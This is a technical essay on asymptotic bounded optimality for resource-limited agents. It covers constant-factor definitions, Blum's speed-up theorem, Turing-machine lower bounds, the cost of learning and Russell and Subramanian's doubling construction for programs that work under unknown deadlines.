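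The drawback depends on which constants can vary. If k can vary, a program may need a different machine to catch up with each rival, and no single faster machine may let it match them all. ABO would then no longer mean that a program "just needs a faster machine". Levin's universal search would also meet the standard, even though it runs all possible programs side by side and can be 2^L times slower than a rival L bits long. Afshani and colleagues describe such algorithms as worse than impractical.

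If only n0 can vary, one speed factor still has to serve against every rival. An algorithm from Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, comes close to this. It spends 10% of its time going through all possible proofs, in search of programs that provably solve the problem within a provable time limit. It spends another 10% calculating those limits for the input it has received, and the remaining 80% running whichever program has the lowest limit so far. Let p be any program with such proofs, and t_p(x) its proven time limit on the input x. Hutter's algorithm then takes at most

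5 t_p(x) + d_p × (the time needed to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

where d_p and c_p depend on p but not on x. If the limit is quick to calculate and grows with the input, the first term eventually dominates, so any k above 5 is enough against every provable rival.

But "eventually" may be very late, because the constant c_p grows exponentially with the length of the proof that p is correct and fast enough. For a proof of 1,000 bits, c_p contains a factor of 2^1001, or about 10^301. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports that Hutter could reduce the multiplicative factor of 5 to just above 1, but objects that the additive constant may still be huge, and that constants beyond 2^500 make no sense within this universe.

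We can ask whether a fixed factor is possible without restricting the rivals to provable ones. *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022) asks whether any complete search problem, meaning one to which all other search problems can be reduced, has an algorithm that no rival can outrun tenfold on an infinite set of inputs. Such an algorithm would have k = 10 against every rival, with only finitely many exceptional inputs for each. The paper does not answer the question.

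Even with k fixed, this repair no longer ensures that there is an input size beyond which the guarantee holds against all rivals at once. At every size N, the table program l_N may still perform far better. That seems a small loss to a designer, since nobody can write those table programs. The larger loss is that n0 no longer depends on the program alone, so a proof of optimality doesn't tell the designer the input size from which the guarantee can be relied on.

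### Limiting the length of programs

The finite program set in Russell and Subramanian's general framework suggests a different repair. M would have limited program memory but unlimited working memory, so it could still take inputs of any size. Their chess computer has 8 megabytes of program memory, or 2^26 bits, so a table of yes-or-no answers to every 26-bit input would fill it, and a table for 27-bit inputs would not fit.

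With finitely many rivals, it doesn't matter whether the constants are chosen before or after the rival. If each rival has its own speed factor k and starting size n0, the largest k and the largest n0 work against all of them, though either could be very large.

This gives up some of the independence from the machine that asymptotic theory is meant to provide. A program that is ABO among those that fit in 8 megabytes may be slower than one that needs 16, by an ever-growing factor. And if no program that fits can solve the problem at every size, there is nothing to compare a program with, so every program counts as ABO, even one that does nothing.

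A finite set does not guarantee a worst-case ABO program either. Suppose only two correct programs fit. Program A takes n² steps when n is even and n³ when it is odd, and program B does the reverse. Each is slower than the other by a factor of n at every second size, so no constant k is enough for either. A program that alternated between A and B until one finished would take about 2n² steps at every size, so it would be ABO. But it would have to contain both programs, so it might not fit.

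Bounded optimality has no such difficulty, since whichever of A and B has the higher expected value is bounded-optimal.

### Problems with no fastest program

Some problems have no ABO program even if the constants can depend on the rival. This follows from a theorem that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967. Weisstein's *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* gives one form of it: there is a computable yes-or-no question such that, for any program that answers it in time T(x), another program answers it in time proportional to the logarithm of T(x). The second program can be sped up in the same way, and so on without end.

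Hartmanis and Hopcroft first prove this for memory use, since a program can reuse the same memory for successive calculations, and then extend it to running time. For an exponential gap, they start from a fast-growing function h, defined by h(1) = 1 and h(n) = 2^(h(n−1)) + 1. Its first four values are 1, 3, 9 and 513, and the fifth has 155 digits.

We number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and define a function f one value at a time. At each n, we look for the first program i below n that is not yet crossed off and that finishes on n using fewer than h(n − i) memory cells. If there is one, we give f(n) a different value from that program's answer and cross the program off. Otherwise, we let f(n) be 0.

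A program that gets crossed off at some n is wrong there, so it does not compute f. So if program i does compute f, it must use at least h(n − i) cells for all large n, a weaker requirement for programs with higher numbers. For any j, some program computes f in at most h(n − j) cells. It stores a finite list of which of the first j programs get crossed off and where, so it never has to simulate them, and the others need less memory to simulate. With j = i + 1, this program uses exponentially less memory than program i on all large inputs. But it has a number of its own, so by the same argument another program with a longer list uses exponentially less memory than it does.

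These rivals, like l_N, are faster because of what they have stored. Letting n0 depend on the rival does not help here, because a longer list makes a rival faster at every size from some point on, while l_N is ahead at only one size. Letting k depend on the rival does not help either, because if l takes at least 2^t steps whenever its rival takes t, then l/k falls behind for any k once t is large. By Theorem 8, no program is worst-case ABO in the classical task environments for such a problem.

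Hartmanis and Hopcroft illustrate this with two computers, one unimaginably fast and the other performing one operation every hundred years. For some functions, whatever program runs on the fast computer, another program on the slow one finishes sooner on all large enough inputs. However, there is no general method for finding the better program. Its author would need to know a value of n by which every program among the first j that will ever be crossed off has been crossed off, and the construction provides no way to calculate that n.

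How much this matters for real tasks is less clear. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) points out that the problems were constructed to prove the theorem, and reports a widespread but unproven belief that no natural problem behaves like this. Hartmanis and Hopcroft prove that many functions have programs nobody can improve by more than a certain fixed amount, but this amount can be far more than a constant factor. Hutter's algorithm avoids Blum's theorem only because it ignores competing programs that lack a proof of correctness.

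Limiting the length of programs stops the endless improvement, because the faster programs need ever longer lists and eventually no longer fit. A machine with finite program memory therefore has a bounded-optimal program even for Blum's problems. A machine with more memory may have a different one, which is exponentially faster on large inputs.

The equivalence fails for average-case ABO even with no limit on length, because a fast enough machine makes up for any finite delay, as it did for the slow chess program. If u(t) is 1/(1 + t), with t measured in steps of M, no rival on M can average more than 1/2. Any program that solves the problem, however slowly, exceeds this average on kM for some finite k, so it is average-case ABO.

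## What ignoring constant factors buys

Russell and Subramanian expected several benefits from loosening bounded optimality by a constant factor, including independence from the details of the machine. They concluded from Theorem 8 that ABO offers "the same degree of theoretical robustness and machine-independence" for agents as asymptotic complexity does for ordinary programs.

For ordinary programs, k absorbs a change of clock speed, compiler or instruction set. For example, if a compiler replaces each of M's instructions with at most five of another computer's, the translated program takes at most five times as many steps. In a classical task environment, this can affect only k. If translation in the other direction has a similar bound, a program that is ABO on one computer is also ABO on the other.

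### A faster clock can change the verdict

This argument doesn't apply to every agent, because the environment's deadlines don't change when the computer does. The three decision rules with a deadline somewhere in the next ten seconds show how the argument can fail. On M itself, r2 ties for the highest value, so it is ABO with k = 1.

If the original machine is instead 2.5 times as fast as M, r3 earns 0.7 − 0.49/2.5 = 0.504. But r2 has a quality of 0.5, so it earns less than 0.5 at any speed, and no speedup factor k lets it match r3. So r2, which is bounded-optimal on M, is not even ABO on a machine 2.5 times as fast.

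By contrast, r3 is not bounded-optimal on M, but it is ABO at every clock speed, because its value approaches 0.7 as k grows and no sequence of these rules earns 0.7 at a finite speed. For the same reason, any sequence that includes r3 is ABO at every clock speed, while any sequence without it is not ABO once the original machine is fast enough. Russell and Subramanian's hope that ABO designs will survive fairly wide changes in speed therefore needs some assumption about the task in addition to the definition of ABO.

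### One tape or two

Changing the type of machine can alter running times by more than any constant factor, even for ordinary programs. The standard example uses Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape with a head that moves one cell at a time. The task is to decide whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome, meaning it reads the same in both directions.

To check whether a string of n symbols is a palindrome, a machine with one tape can store and erase the first symbol, move to the far end, compare and erase the last symbol, and move back for the next pair. This takes about n²/2 moves. A machine with two tapes can copy the string onto the second tape, return one head to the start, and then move the two heads in opposite directions while comparing symbols. This takes about 3n moves. For a million symbols, the one-tape machine needs about 500 billion moves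 and the two-tape machine about 3 million.

Fred Hennie showed in the 1960s that every program for recognizing palindromes on a one-tape machine needs a number of moves that grows at least as fast as n². When the head crosses from one cell to the next, it carries only the machine's internal state, which has s possible values. Consider strings made of n/3 arbitrary binary symbols, then n/3 zeros, then the first part reversed. If two of these strings produced the same sequence of states at some boundary among the zeros, the machine would also accept the left part of one joined to the right part of the other, which is not a palindrome. So the 2^(n/3) strings need 2^(n/3) different sequences at each boundary, and most of these sequences must be at least about n/(3 log s) states long. Over the n/3 boundaries, this adds up to at least about n²/(9 log s) moves.

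Suppose a correct answer is worth less the later it comes, and programs can have at most 1,024 states. On the one-tape machine, the program that walks back and forth takes at most about 45 times as long as the best possible program, so it is worst-case ABO. On the two-tape machine, the same program is slower than the competing program by a factor of about n/6, which grows with n, so no constant increase in machine speed can make up for it.

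Russell and Subramanian's sentence is still true as written, since classical complexity theory has the same limitation. But k does not cover every hardware change. For example, a computer with a thousand processors is not the machine kM with k = 1000, because a program that must do its steps one after another gains no speed from the extra processors.

The constants in the Turing machine model are also somewhat arbitrary, as Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed in 1965 with the linear speedup theorem. If a machine with at least two tapes solves a problem in T(n) steps, we can build a new one in which each tape symbol stands for a block of m old symbols. By reading the current block and its two neighbours, the new machine can do m of the old machine's steps in about six. It must first read and compress the input, so its total time is a little over n + 6T(n)/m. With m = 60, a long computation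 takes about a tenth of the time.

The speed-up requires a bigger alphabet. If the old machine used two symbols, the new one needs 2^60, or about 10^18, and its table of rules must cover all of them. The theorem gives theorists a good reason to ignore constant factors on Turing machines, but engineers can't use it to make a machine faster without also making it more complex.

It also causes trouble for any definition that fixes k before choosing the rival. If rivals can have alphabets of any size and T(n) grows faster than n, then for every k some rival is more than k times as fast on all large inputs. Letting n0 depend on the rival does not help. Russell and Subramanian avoid this problem because they use a single universal machine with a fixed alphabet. A program that simulates a larger alphabet on that machine has to encode each larger-alphabet symbol as several of the machine's own, which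 cancels the speedup.

Theorists who want results that hold for all the usual sequential machines also ignore polynomial factors. A one-tape machine can simulate T steps of a two-tape machine in about T² steps, and the other standard models can also simulate one another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A version of ABO that ignored polynomial factors would let the speed factor grow as a power of n, so the palindrome program would qualify on both machines.

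If the standard ignored polynomial factors as well as constant ones, many bad programs would also pass. A program that sorts in n² steps would count as no worse than merge sort, as would one that takes n^10 steps, which is 10^60 steps for a million items. Only programs that are slower by more than every power of n, such as exhaustive searches, would fail. A designer also can't buy a computer whose speed rises with the difficulty of the input, whereas a computer 45 times as fast is at least a specific machine.

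### Learning at no cost

In 1997 Russell suggested another benefit, which he called "no-cost" results. A designer may want an agent to spend some of its time on learning or metareasoning (deciding what to think about). Under strict bounded optimality, the designer would have to show that the benefit outweighs the time lost on the exact machine. Under ABO, the designer only has to show that the extra work takes no more than a fixed fraction of the time.

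Suppose a program l is ABO with speed factor k, and an agent interleaves l's instructions with another activity, such as learning, that takes a fraction f of every short stretch of time and doesn't interfere with l's choices. l then runs at 1 − f of its former speed. On a machine k/(1 − f) times as fast as M, it runs exactly as it would alone on kM, so the combined program is also ABO. The speed factor doubles if the agent spends half its time learning, and becomes 100 times as large if it spends 99% of its time learning.

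The derivation holds whatever the other activity is. An agent that spends 99% of its time counting upwards and discarding the result passes with the same k as one that spends that time learning. The argument therefore proves only that a faster machine can make up for any harm learning does, which is a much weaker claim than that learning helps. On M itself, losing half of its time makes r2 finish after 10 seconds, when the last possible deadline has arrived, so its value drops from 0.25 to zero.

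The fraction f must also stay below some fixed number less than 1. Metareasoning can break this condition. If an agent compared all 2^n subsets of its n decision rules before each choice, the fraction of its time spent on these comparisons would approach 1 as n grows, and no constant factor in machine speed would make up for the lost time.

For learning, there is a cost that a faster machine does not reduce at all. Russell and Subramanian analyse a learner that sits outside the agent and supplies it with decision rules. From a set of training episodes, it learns one rule for each possible run time and estimates the quality of each. Suppose that each rule is probably within ε of the best rule with its run time, and that each estimate is probably within ε_q of the true quality. Their Theorem 7 then bounds the value lost by the program built from these rules, compared with the best program possible:

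V(l_opt, M, **E**) − V(l, M, **E**) ≤ ε + 2ε_q

One ε_q covers the chance that the learner underrated the rules it should have used, and the other that it overrated the rules it did use. With ε = 0.02 and ε_q = 0.01, the loss is at most 0.04. If m is the number of rules in the best program, and δ and δ_q are the chances that a given rule or estimate misses its target, Russell and Subramanian put the probability of staying within the bound at more than 1 − m(δ + δ_q). (Strictly, the estimates have to be good for all the learned rules and not just m of them, because the program may include a different rule that looked better than it was.)

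The number of episodes needed grows as a power of 1/ε and 1/ε_q, and the environment determines how fast they arrive. If a mail sorter needs 10,000 letters to learn from and receives six a minute, learning takes about 28 hours, whether it runs on M or on 1000M. Its mistakes during those hours lower its value. A faster machine can therefore make up for the computing that learning requires, but not for the time needed to gather experience.

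An agent that learns throughout its life has a further difficulty. If it searches everything it knows before each decision, the search takes longer as its knowledge grows, and f approaches 1. Orton (2023), in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, designs a lifelong learner that on average does at least as well as if it had known in advance which pieces of knowledge would be good. The guarantee depends on the learner not accumulating knowledge too fast.

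Russell and Subramanian raise the opposite problem: an agent whose program is too small to hold what it would need in the long run. They expect such an agent to have no stable best configuration. It would have to plan for a shorter horizon and rewrite itself as it became obsolete.

### When one design dominates another

Russell also hoped to compare whole classes of design. One class dominates another if it has a capability that the other lacks and can't make up for with any constant speed-up. Under the ABO definition, this means the better class contains a program that, running on machine M, outperforms every program in the worse class at some large complexities, even if the worse program runs on kM, a machine k times faster, for any constant k.

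*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) gives a small example of what such a capability might be. In a row of zeros and ones, each cell becomes the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbour at every step, with 1 + 1 = 0. The task is to find the value of one cell after T steps, where T is a power of two. Simulating the row step by step takes T(T + 1)/2 updates. But after two steps, the right-hand neighbour has been added twice and cancels, so the cell's new value is the sum of its original value and that of the cell two places to its right. By repeated doubling, its value after T steps is the sum of its original value and that of the cell T places to its right.

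A program that uses this shortcut only has to move along the row and add two bits. For T = 2^20, it makes about a million moves, while the simulation makes 550 billion updates. If the value of an answer keeps falling with time, designs that can use the shortcut dominate designs that can only simulate.

Designs that can learn don't necessarily dominate designs that can't, because a program that never learns could have had the shortcut built in from the start. To prove that learning dominates, one would need a class of environments with so many possible shortcuts that no program on M could hold them all.

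Another candidate is an agent's ability to stop thinking early when a decision is easy. A theorem in *Looped Actor* (Rusch, Seyde and colleagues, 2026) compares adaptive programs, which can stop early, with fixed-runtime programs, which take the same number of steps on every input of a given length. The paper constructs a family of tasks in which the agent chooses once between two actions, 0 and 1. The input is one bit followed by a string of n bits.

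If the first bit is 0, the task is easy, and the right action is 0. If the first bit is 1, the string may contain the code of a program. The right action is then found by running that program on the input for up to n² steps and taking the opposite of its answer. (It is 0 if there is no valid program, or no answer in time.)

If a program finishes within n² steps on the hard input that contains its own code, it must be wrong, because its answer makes the opposite answer right. A fixed-runtime program that is always right must therefore run for more than n² steps on every input, including the easy ones. An adaptive program can run longer on only the hard inputs. These take at most q(n) steps, where q is some polynomial, and occur with probability 1/q(n), so they add at most 1 to the expected number of steps, for a total of at most cn + 1 for some constant c. All the programs compared are shorter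 than a fixed length, and n must be large enough for any of them to fit inside the input string.

As stated, the theorem does not show dominance in Russell's sense, even though the ratio between n² and cn + 1 grows without limit. The reward depends only on the action, not on its timing, so a fixed-runtime program that is always right earns the full reward of 1 on M and is ABO with k = 1.

If every step carries a small penalty, a fixed-runtime program can do well by ignoring the hard question and answering 0 at once. It is wrong only if the input is hard and the string contains a working program, and fewer than one string in 2^((n−1)/2) contains one. Unless the penalty is also exponentially small, a slightly faster machine makes up for the loss from these errors, and the program that always answers 0 is ABO.

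With a small enough time penalty, the theorem does become a dominance result. Let the penalty per step be 2^(−n)/(n² q(n)). A fixed-runtime program that is ever wrong loses at least 2^(−n)/q(n), since that is the probability of each hard input. One that is never wrong on kM loses more than 2^(−n)/(k q(n)) to the time penalty. For any constant k, both losses exceed the adaptive program's time penalty on M once n is large enough. But the best fixed-runtime program is then only about 2^(−n) worse. For programs of up to 1,000 bits, the proof needs n to be at least 2,001, which makes the difference less than 10^(−600). The ABO inequality has no allowance for differences in value too small to matter.

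An adaptive program does significantly better than a fixed-runtime one only when hard decisions are common and deadlines differ. Suppose half of a mail sorter's letters are easy to read but must leave within 10n steps of M, while the other half can wait 10n³ steps but take at least n³ to read. An adaptive sorter that recognises the easy letters could handle both. A fixed-runtime sorter on kM must finish within 10kn instructions to meet the easy letters' deadline, but once n² exceeds 10k, the hard letters need more instructions than that. It therefore gets at most half of the letters right when n is large enough, whatever the constant speed-up k. For k = 1000, this is true for every n above 100.

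Even the worst-case version of ABO would not reward stopping early if the analyst treated each letter as a separate environment and gave all letters the same value function. If the value falls with time, an adaptive program's value is lowest on its slowest input, and a program that took that long on every input would have the same lowest value. For stopping early to count, the environment must have one score that covers easy and hard inputs together.

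Rusch and colleagues also found a constant-factor speed-up, which ABO ignores. They trained a small neural network to play Boxoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to target squares on a 10 × 10 board. The network passes its working state through the same block of computation repeatedly until its choice of move settles, up to a limit of 16 loops. A version that always ran 16 loops solved puzzles about as often as this adaptive one, while versions with 4 or 8 loops did clearly worse. The adaptive version stopped before the limit in more than 95% of trajectories, and Rusch and colleagues report a speed-up of over 60%. This saves money on computing, but the version that always runs 16 loops would be at least as fast as the adaptive one if its computer were 16 times as fast.

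Sunehag compares systems without ignoring constant factors. A system's "grasp" of a task is the set of performance levels it can reach with each amount of work, given a fixed amount of outside information. One system's grasp dominates another's if it can reach every level the other can and needs no more work to do so. Sunehag also compares the work needed for a given reliability. Suppose one language model gives a right answer in 10% of attempts and another in 40%. To succeed with 90% probability, a procedure that keeps trying until a check succeeds needs a budget of 22 attempts with the first model and 5 with the second. Under ABO, this factor of 4.4 would not count. The drawback of the stricter comparison is that many pairs have no winner, because one system does better with little computation and the other with a lot.

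### Few theorems since 1995

In 1997 Russell thought it too early to tell how useful ABO would be. In 2016 he still argued that bounded optimality was closer than perfect rationality to what people mean by intelligence, and that it narrowed the gap between theory and practice. The second (2003) and third (2010) editions of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which he wrote with Peter Norvig, describe ABO briefly in the last chapter, without new results. Their definition is simpler than the ones from 1995: a program is ABO if, on a machine k times as fast, it outperforms a program that is bounded-optimal on M. If "outperforms" refers to expected value, this is close to the average-case version, which any finite delay can satisfy.

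Few theorems about ABO have been proved, and the main ones are still those in the 1995 paper. Later researchers mostly cite that paper for its general message. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (2023), for example, cites it for the view that the relationship between intelligence and limited resources is fundamental. Orton's survey of bounded rationality in computer science covers players that are finite automata or arbitrary programs, and algorithms that trade time for quality, but it includes no results on ABO.

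The best-known later results on optimality up to a constant are about general problem solvers such as Hutter's. *2006* (2007), an essay on the past and future of AI, argues that a huge additive constant keeps Hutter's method from being the "holy grail" of computer science, and turns to forms of optimality that are not merely asymptotic.

Orton gives a reason why general theorems are hard to find. A theory of how a program with limited resources should play any game would also have to cover a game whose aim is to factor large integers. It would then have to imply something about the best possible factoring program, and as of 2023, decades of research had not settled whether an efficient one exists.

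ABO still faces this obstacle. By Theorem 8, proving that a factoring program is ABO means proving that no other program is faster by more than a constant factor. Ignoring constants makes this easier than counting steps exactly, but complexity theorists can match upper and lower bounds this closely for few problems, and often only by restricting what programs may do, as with sorting by comparisons. Researchers can make more progress by assuming they have ABO programs for simple tasks and asking what they can build from those programs.

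## One program for every deadline: the doubling construction

Russell and Subramanian constructed a single program for agents that do not know how much time they will have. An ABO program is ABO for a particular value function, which specifies how quickly an answer loses value, so a mail sorter designed for six letters a minute may do badly at twelve. Their construction joins programs that are each ABO for a single known deadline into one that is ABO for many kinds of time pressure. The combined program needs a machine at most four times as fast as the one its parts need.

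Under strict bounded optimality, no single program is best for every deadline, even with only three decision rules, r1, r2 and r3 (with qualities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and run times of 2, 5 and 7 seconds). The best program must run r1 first if the deadline is at exactly 2 seconds, but r2 first if it is at exactly 5 seconds, because r2 would otherwise finish too late. No sequence can do both on M, but a faster machine has time to run both rules.

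### The family of value functions

Russell and Subramanian consider a family of value functions that differ only in how value depends on time, for example in the cost per second of a waiting taxi or the probability distribution of a deadline. All of them must rank the possible actions in the same order at every moment. Fixed deadlines, time costs and stochastic deadlines can belong to one family if they share the same measure of quality.

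A program is universally asymptotically bounded-optimal (UABO) for a family of value functions, in a class of environments **E** on a machine M, if it is ABO there for every function in the family. The word "universal" comes from Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's 1993 work on scheduling randomized algorithms.

The condition on ranking excludes some real tasks. Suppose a doctor must choose between two drugs, one that works better in the first hour of an illness and one that works better after that. Delay then changes which drug is right, as well as how much the right one helps. A program that answers well for a ten-minute deadline could recommend the wrong drug two hours later.

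The definition allows a different speed factor k for each value function in the family, but Russell and Subramanian's construction can use the same k for all of them.

### Running the same task for longer and longer

The construction comes from *Composing Real-Time Systems*, a 1991 paper by Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein that distinguishes two kinds of algorithm that give better answers when they have more time. A contract algorithm must be given its running time in advance and may return nothing useful if it is stopped earlier. An interruptible algorithm can be stopped at any moment and returns its best answer so far.

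A chess program that chooses its search depth based on the time allowed is a contract algorithm, because if stopped halfway, it may not have compared all the moves. Hill climbing, which repeatedly makes small improvements to a complete solution, is interruptible. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues explain in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (2002) that interruptible algorithms are more convenient to use, but contract algorithms are often easier to design and maintain.

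Russell and Zilberstein convert a contract algorithm into an interruptible one by running it for 1 second, then from scratch for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, the agent uses the answer from the longest finished run. Game-playing programs do something similar when they search one move ahead, then two, then three.

Russell and Subramanian's universal program, l_U, has the same structure, but each run can use a different program:

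l_U = l_0, l_1, l_2, l_3, …

Here l_j is any program that is ABO for a fixed deadline at 2^j × ε, where ε is shorter than the run time of any program that does something. A test of whether to stop follows each l_j. The machine only has to be able to run programs one after another, return an answer if a condition holds, and run the null program, which does nothing.

The sequence needs a shortest run, and a schedule with a first run can't guarantee anything until that run finishes. *Composing Real-Time Systems* therefore limits its guarantee to interruptions after the first unit of time. *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) avoids the problem by treating the doubling runs as if they extended backwards without end, through 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For l_U, the choice of ε removes the problem because no rival on M has an answer before ε either.

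### Where the factor of four comes from

The standard measure of what this conversion costs is the acceleration ratio. In the notation of *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* (2024), X is a schedule of runs and ℓ(X, T) is the length of the longest run that X has completed by time T. The acceleration ratio is

acc(X) = sup T/ℓ(X, T)

where the supremum is over all interruption times T. The comparison is with an ideal algorithm that knows T in advance and spends all of it on a single run, as *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving* (2018) explains.

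Between the end of one run and the end of the next, T grows while ℓ stays the same. The ratio is therefore worst just before a run ends, when the agent has used nearly all of the run's time but does not yet have its answer. Bernstein and colleagues prove this lemma for any schedule.

Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the run of length 2^(j+1) is about to end. The elapsed time is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(j+1) = 2^(j+2) − 1

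and the longest completed run has length 2^j. The ratio is therefore

(2^(j+2) − 1)/2^j = 4 − 1/2^j

For example, just before a run of 16 seconds ends, 31 seconds have passed and the longest completed run took 8 seconds, which gives a ratio of 3.875. This peak ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer but never reaches it. Just after a run ends, the ratio falls to about 2.

On a machine four times as fast as M, l_U does in t seconds the work it would do in 4t seconds on M. By then it has completed a run equivalent to at least t seconds on M, so its answer is as good as that of a t-second run on M.

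The runs could also grow by some factor b other than 2. Let L be the length of the longest completed run. Just before the next run ends, the agent has spent about L/(b − 1) on all the earlier runs, L on the longest completed one and bL on the unfinished one. Dividing the total by L gives

1/(b − 1) + 1 + b = b²/(b − 1)

If b is close to 1, the agent wastes most of its time on earlier runs. If b is large, it wastes most of its time on the unfinished one. With x = b − 1, the ratio is x + 1/x + 2, which is smallest at x = 1. So b = 2 is the best factor and gives 4. Growing by a factor of 1.5 or 3 gives 4.5, and growing tenfold gives about 11. (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing later proved that no schedule of any kind on a single processor has a ratio below 4.)

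### The three rules on a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian apply the construction to the three rules with ε = 1 second. The deadlines for the parts are then 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds. No rule finishes within 1 second, r1 is the best that finishes within 2 or 4, and r3 is the best that finishes within 8. So l_U does nothing, runs r1, runs r1 again and then runs r3. (Later parts just repeat r3, which adds nothing.)

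On 4M, these rules finish at 0.5, 1 and 2.75 seconds. If the actual deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, the value of l_U is

(2.25 × 0.2 + 7.25 × 0.7)/10 = 0.5525

The best sequence on M earns 0.25. Russell and Subramanian also plot the two performance profiles, and the profile of l_U on 4M is never below the other.

On M itself, r3 finishes at 11 seconds, after the last possible deadline. The program therefore earns 0.2 for any deadline between 2 and 10 seconds, which gives it a value of 0.16. A designer who installed l_U without buying a faster machine would lose about a third of the value of the best sequence.

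But here l_U catches up on a machine only about 1.31 times as fast as M, rather than four times. On a machine s times as fast as M, with s at least 1.1, its value is 0.7 − 0.59/s, which equals 0.25 when s is about 1.31.

A speed of 1.31 is enough only for this distribution of deadlines. If the deadline is always at 5 seconds, r2 earns 0.5 on M, while l_U at that speed still has only r1's answer, worth 0.2. For l_U to match every rival at every moment, r3 must finish within 5 seconds, which requires a speed of 11/5 = 2.2.

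The required speed also depends on ε, which can be any length of time under 2 seconds in this example. The table shows two alternatives to Russell and Subramanian's choice.

| ε (seconds) | Rules in l_U | Finishing times on M (seconds) | Value on M | Speed that matches the best expected value | Speed that matches every rival at every moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | r1, r1, r3 | 2, 4, 11 | 0.16 | 1.31 | 2.2 |
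| 1.25 | r1, r2, r3 | 2, 7, 14 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.75 | r1, r3 | 2, 9 | 0.21 | 1.09 | 1.8 |

With ε = 1.25, l_U happens to be one of the bounded-optimal sequences on M. With ε = 1.75, it doesn't run r1 twice, and no other sequence of these rules can match every rival at every moment on a slower machine. The designer could also delete the second r1 from the original program, since running the same rule twice on the same input gives the same answer.

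A larger library brings the required speed closer to four. Suppose a mail sorter has forty networks, with run times of 1, 2, 3, ..., 40 seconds, and longer runs always give better answers. The universal program l_U runs the networks that take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 40 seconds, in that order. The 17-second network is the hardest rival to match. The first run in l_U that is at least as good takes 32 seconds, and on M it finishes after 63 seconds. The required speed is therefore 63/17, or about 3.7.

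### The general guarantee

In these examples, each part of l_U is exactly the best choice for its deadline. Russell and Subramanian's Lemma 6 covers parts that are only ABO, so that each l_j has its own speed factor k_j and its own threshold of complexity n_j. Write Q*(t, l, M, n, **E**) for the lowest value that a program l can earn if it is interrupted at time t, over all environments of complexity n. According to the lemma, if l_i is ABO for some value function in the family, then at every time t

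Q*(t, l_U, kM, n, **E**) ≥ Q*(t, l_i, M, n, **E**)

provided that k is at least four times the largest k_j, and n is above the largest n_j.

To see why, let K be the largest k_j, and consider a rival running on M until time t. Let D be the first deadline on the doubling list that is not before t, so that D is less than 2t. The rival can keep whatever answer it has at t until D. The part of l_U designed for D does at least as well by D on KM as any rival does on M. This part and all the earlier ones together take less than 2D on KM, and so less than 4t. On 4KM they therefore finish before t. One factor of two comes from rounding t up to D, and the other from running the earlier parts first.

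This argument assumes that each part stops on time. Once a program has missed a fixed deadline, nothing it does can change its score, so a part can be ABO for its deadline and still run forever on some inputs. Inside l_U, such a part would prevent every later part from running. A timer can prevent this by stopping each part after the number of instructions KM executes before that part's deadline.

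A more serious assumption is that the largest k_j and the largest n_j exist. There are infinitely many parts, so their constants may have no upper limit. In the earlier sorting task, for example, a sorted list earns 1 and declining earns 0.1. With a deadline of 2^j seconds, the program that always declines is ABO with k_j = 1 and n_j equal to 2^j billion, so n_j grows without limit as j increases.

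A designer could therefore use the declining program for every part, and l_U would never sort anything. The same family includes a value function under which a sorted list is worth 1 however late it comes. Under that function, merge sort earns 1 on M for lists of every length, while this l_U earns 0.1 on any machine, so l_U is not UABO even though each of its parts is ABO for its own deadline. Lemma 6 does not apply because the thresholds n_j double from one part to the next and have no maximum.

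Merge sort could fill every slot, with a test that rejects lists too long for the deadline, and the result would be much more useful. But the definition of ABO for a fixed deadline does not distinguish between these two choices. To apply the lemma, the designer must show that a single speed factor and a single threshold work for all the parts.

This difficulty doesn't arise in two cases. The first is when there is a last possible deadline, because only finitely many parts matter and their constants have a maximum. The second is the mail-sorting model, where the quality of a rule doesn't depend on the complexity of the input and the designer can choose the best rule for each deadline, so every k_j is 1 and a machine four times as fast is enough.

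### Knowing when to stop

Lemma 6 guarantees that l_U has a good answer at every moment, but l_U must also act at the right moment. If a herald announces the deadline, l_U can keep running until the herald arrives and then act on its best answer. Russell and Subramanian's Theorem 10 states that l_U is UABO for stochastic deadlines under this rule. Since l_U on kM has an answer at least as good as its rival's at every moment, it does at least as well on average for any distribution of the deadline, and it doesn't need to know that distribution.

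A taxi with its meter running gives no such signal. Waiting may add more to the fare than a better answer is worth, and l_U cannot determine whether it does without some information about the fare. For value functions that depend on time in a known way, Russell and Subramanian therefore give l_U an extra input they call an aspiration level, which is the quality of the answer that the ABO program l_i for that value function has when it acts on M. l_U stops as soon as it has an answer at least that good.

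If l_i acts at time t_i, Lemma 6 implies that l_U on kM reaches the aspiration level no later than t_i. It therefore acts at least as early, with an answer at least as good. Theorem 9 concludes that l_U with a suitable aspiration level is UABO for deterministic time-dependence. (This assumes that the task does not penalize acting too early.)

Suppose the taxi costs 0.05 per second. Of the three rules, r3 is the best on M, where it earns 0.35, so the aspiration level is 0.7. On 4M, l_U with ε = 1 reaches this level after 2.75 seconds and earns 0.5625. If the taxi instead costs 0.3 per second, no rule is worth running on M, and the best program gives up at once and earns 0. The aspiration level is then 0, so l_U also stops at once. With the old level of 0.7, it would have run until r3 finished and earned −0.125 on 4M.

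The definition of UABO allows a different k for each value function, so a program in this small example could ignore the aspiration level and always wait for r3. If each second of delay reduces the value by c, with c at least 0.1, this program needs a k of at least 11c/0.7, or about 16c, to match the program that gives up at once. When c is 10, it needs a machine 157 times as fast. With the right aspiration level, a factor of four is enough for any time penalty. If answers keep improving for ever, a program that waits for the best one never acts, however fast the machine.

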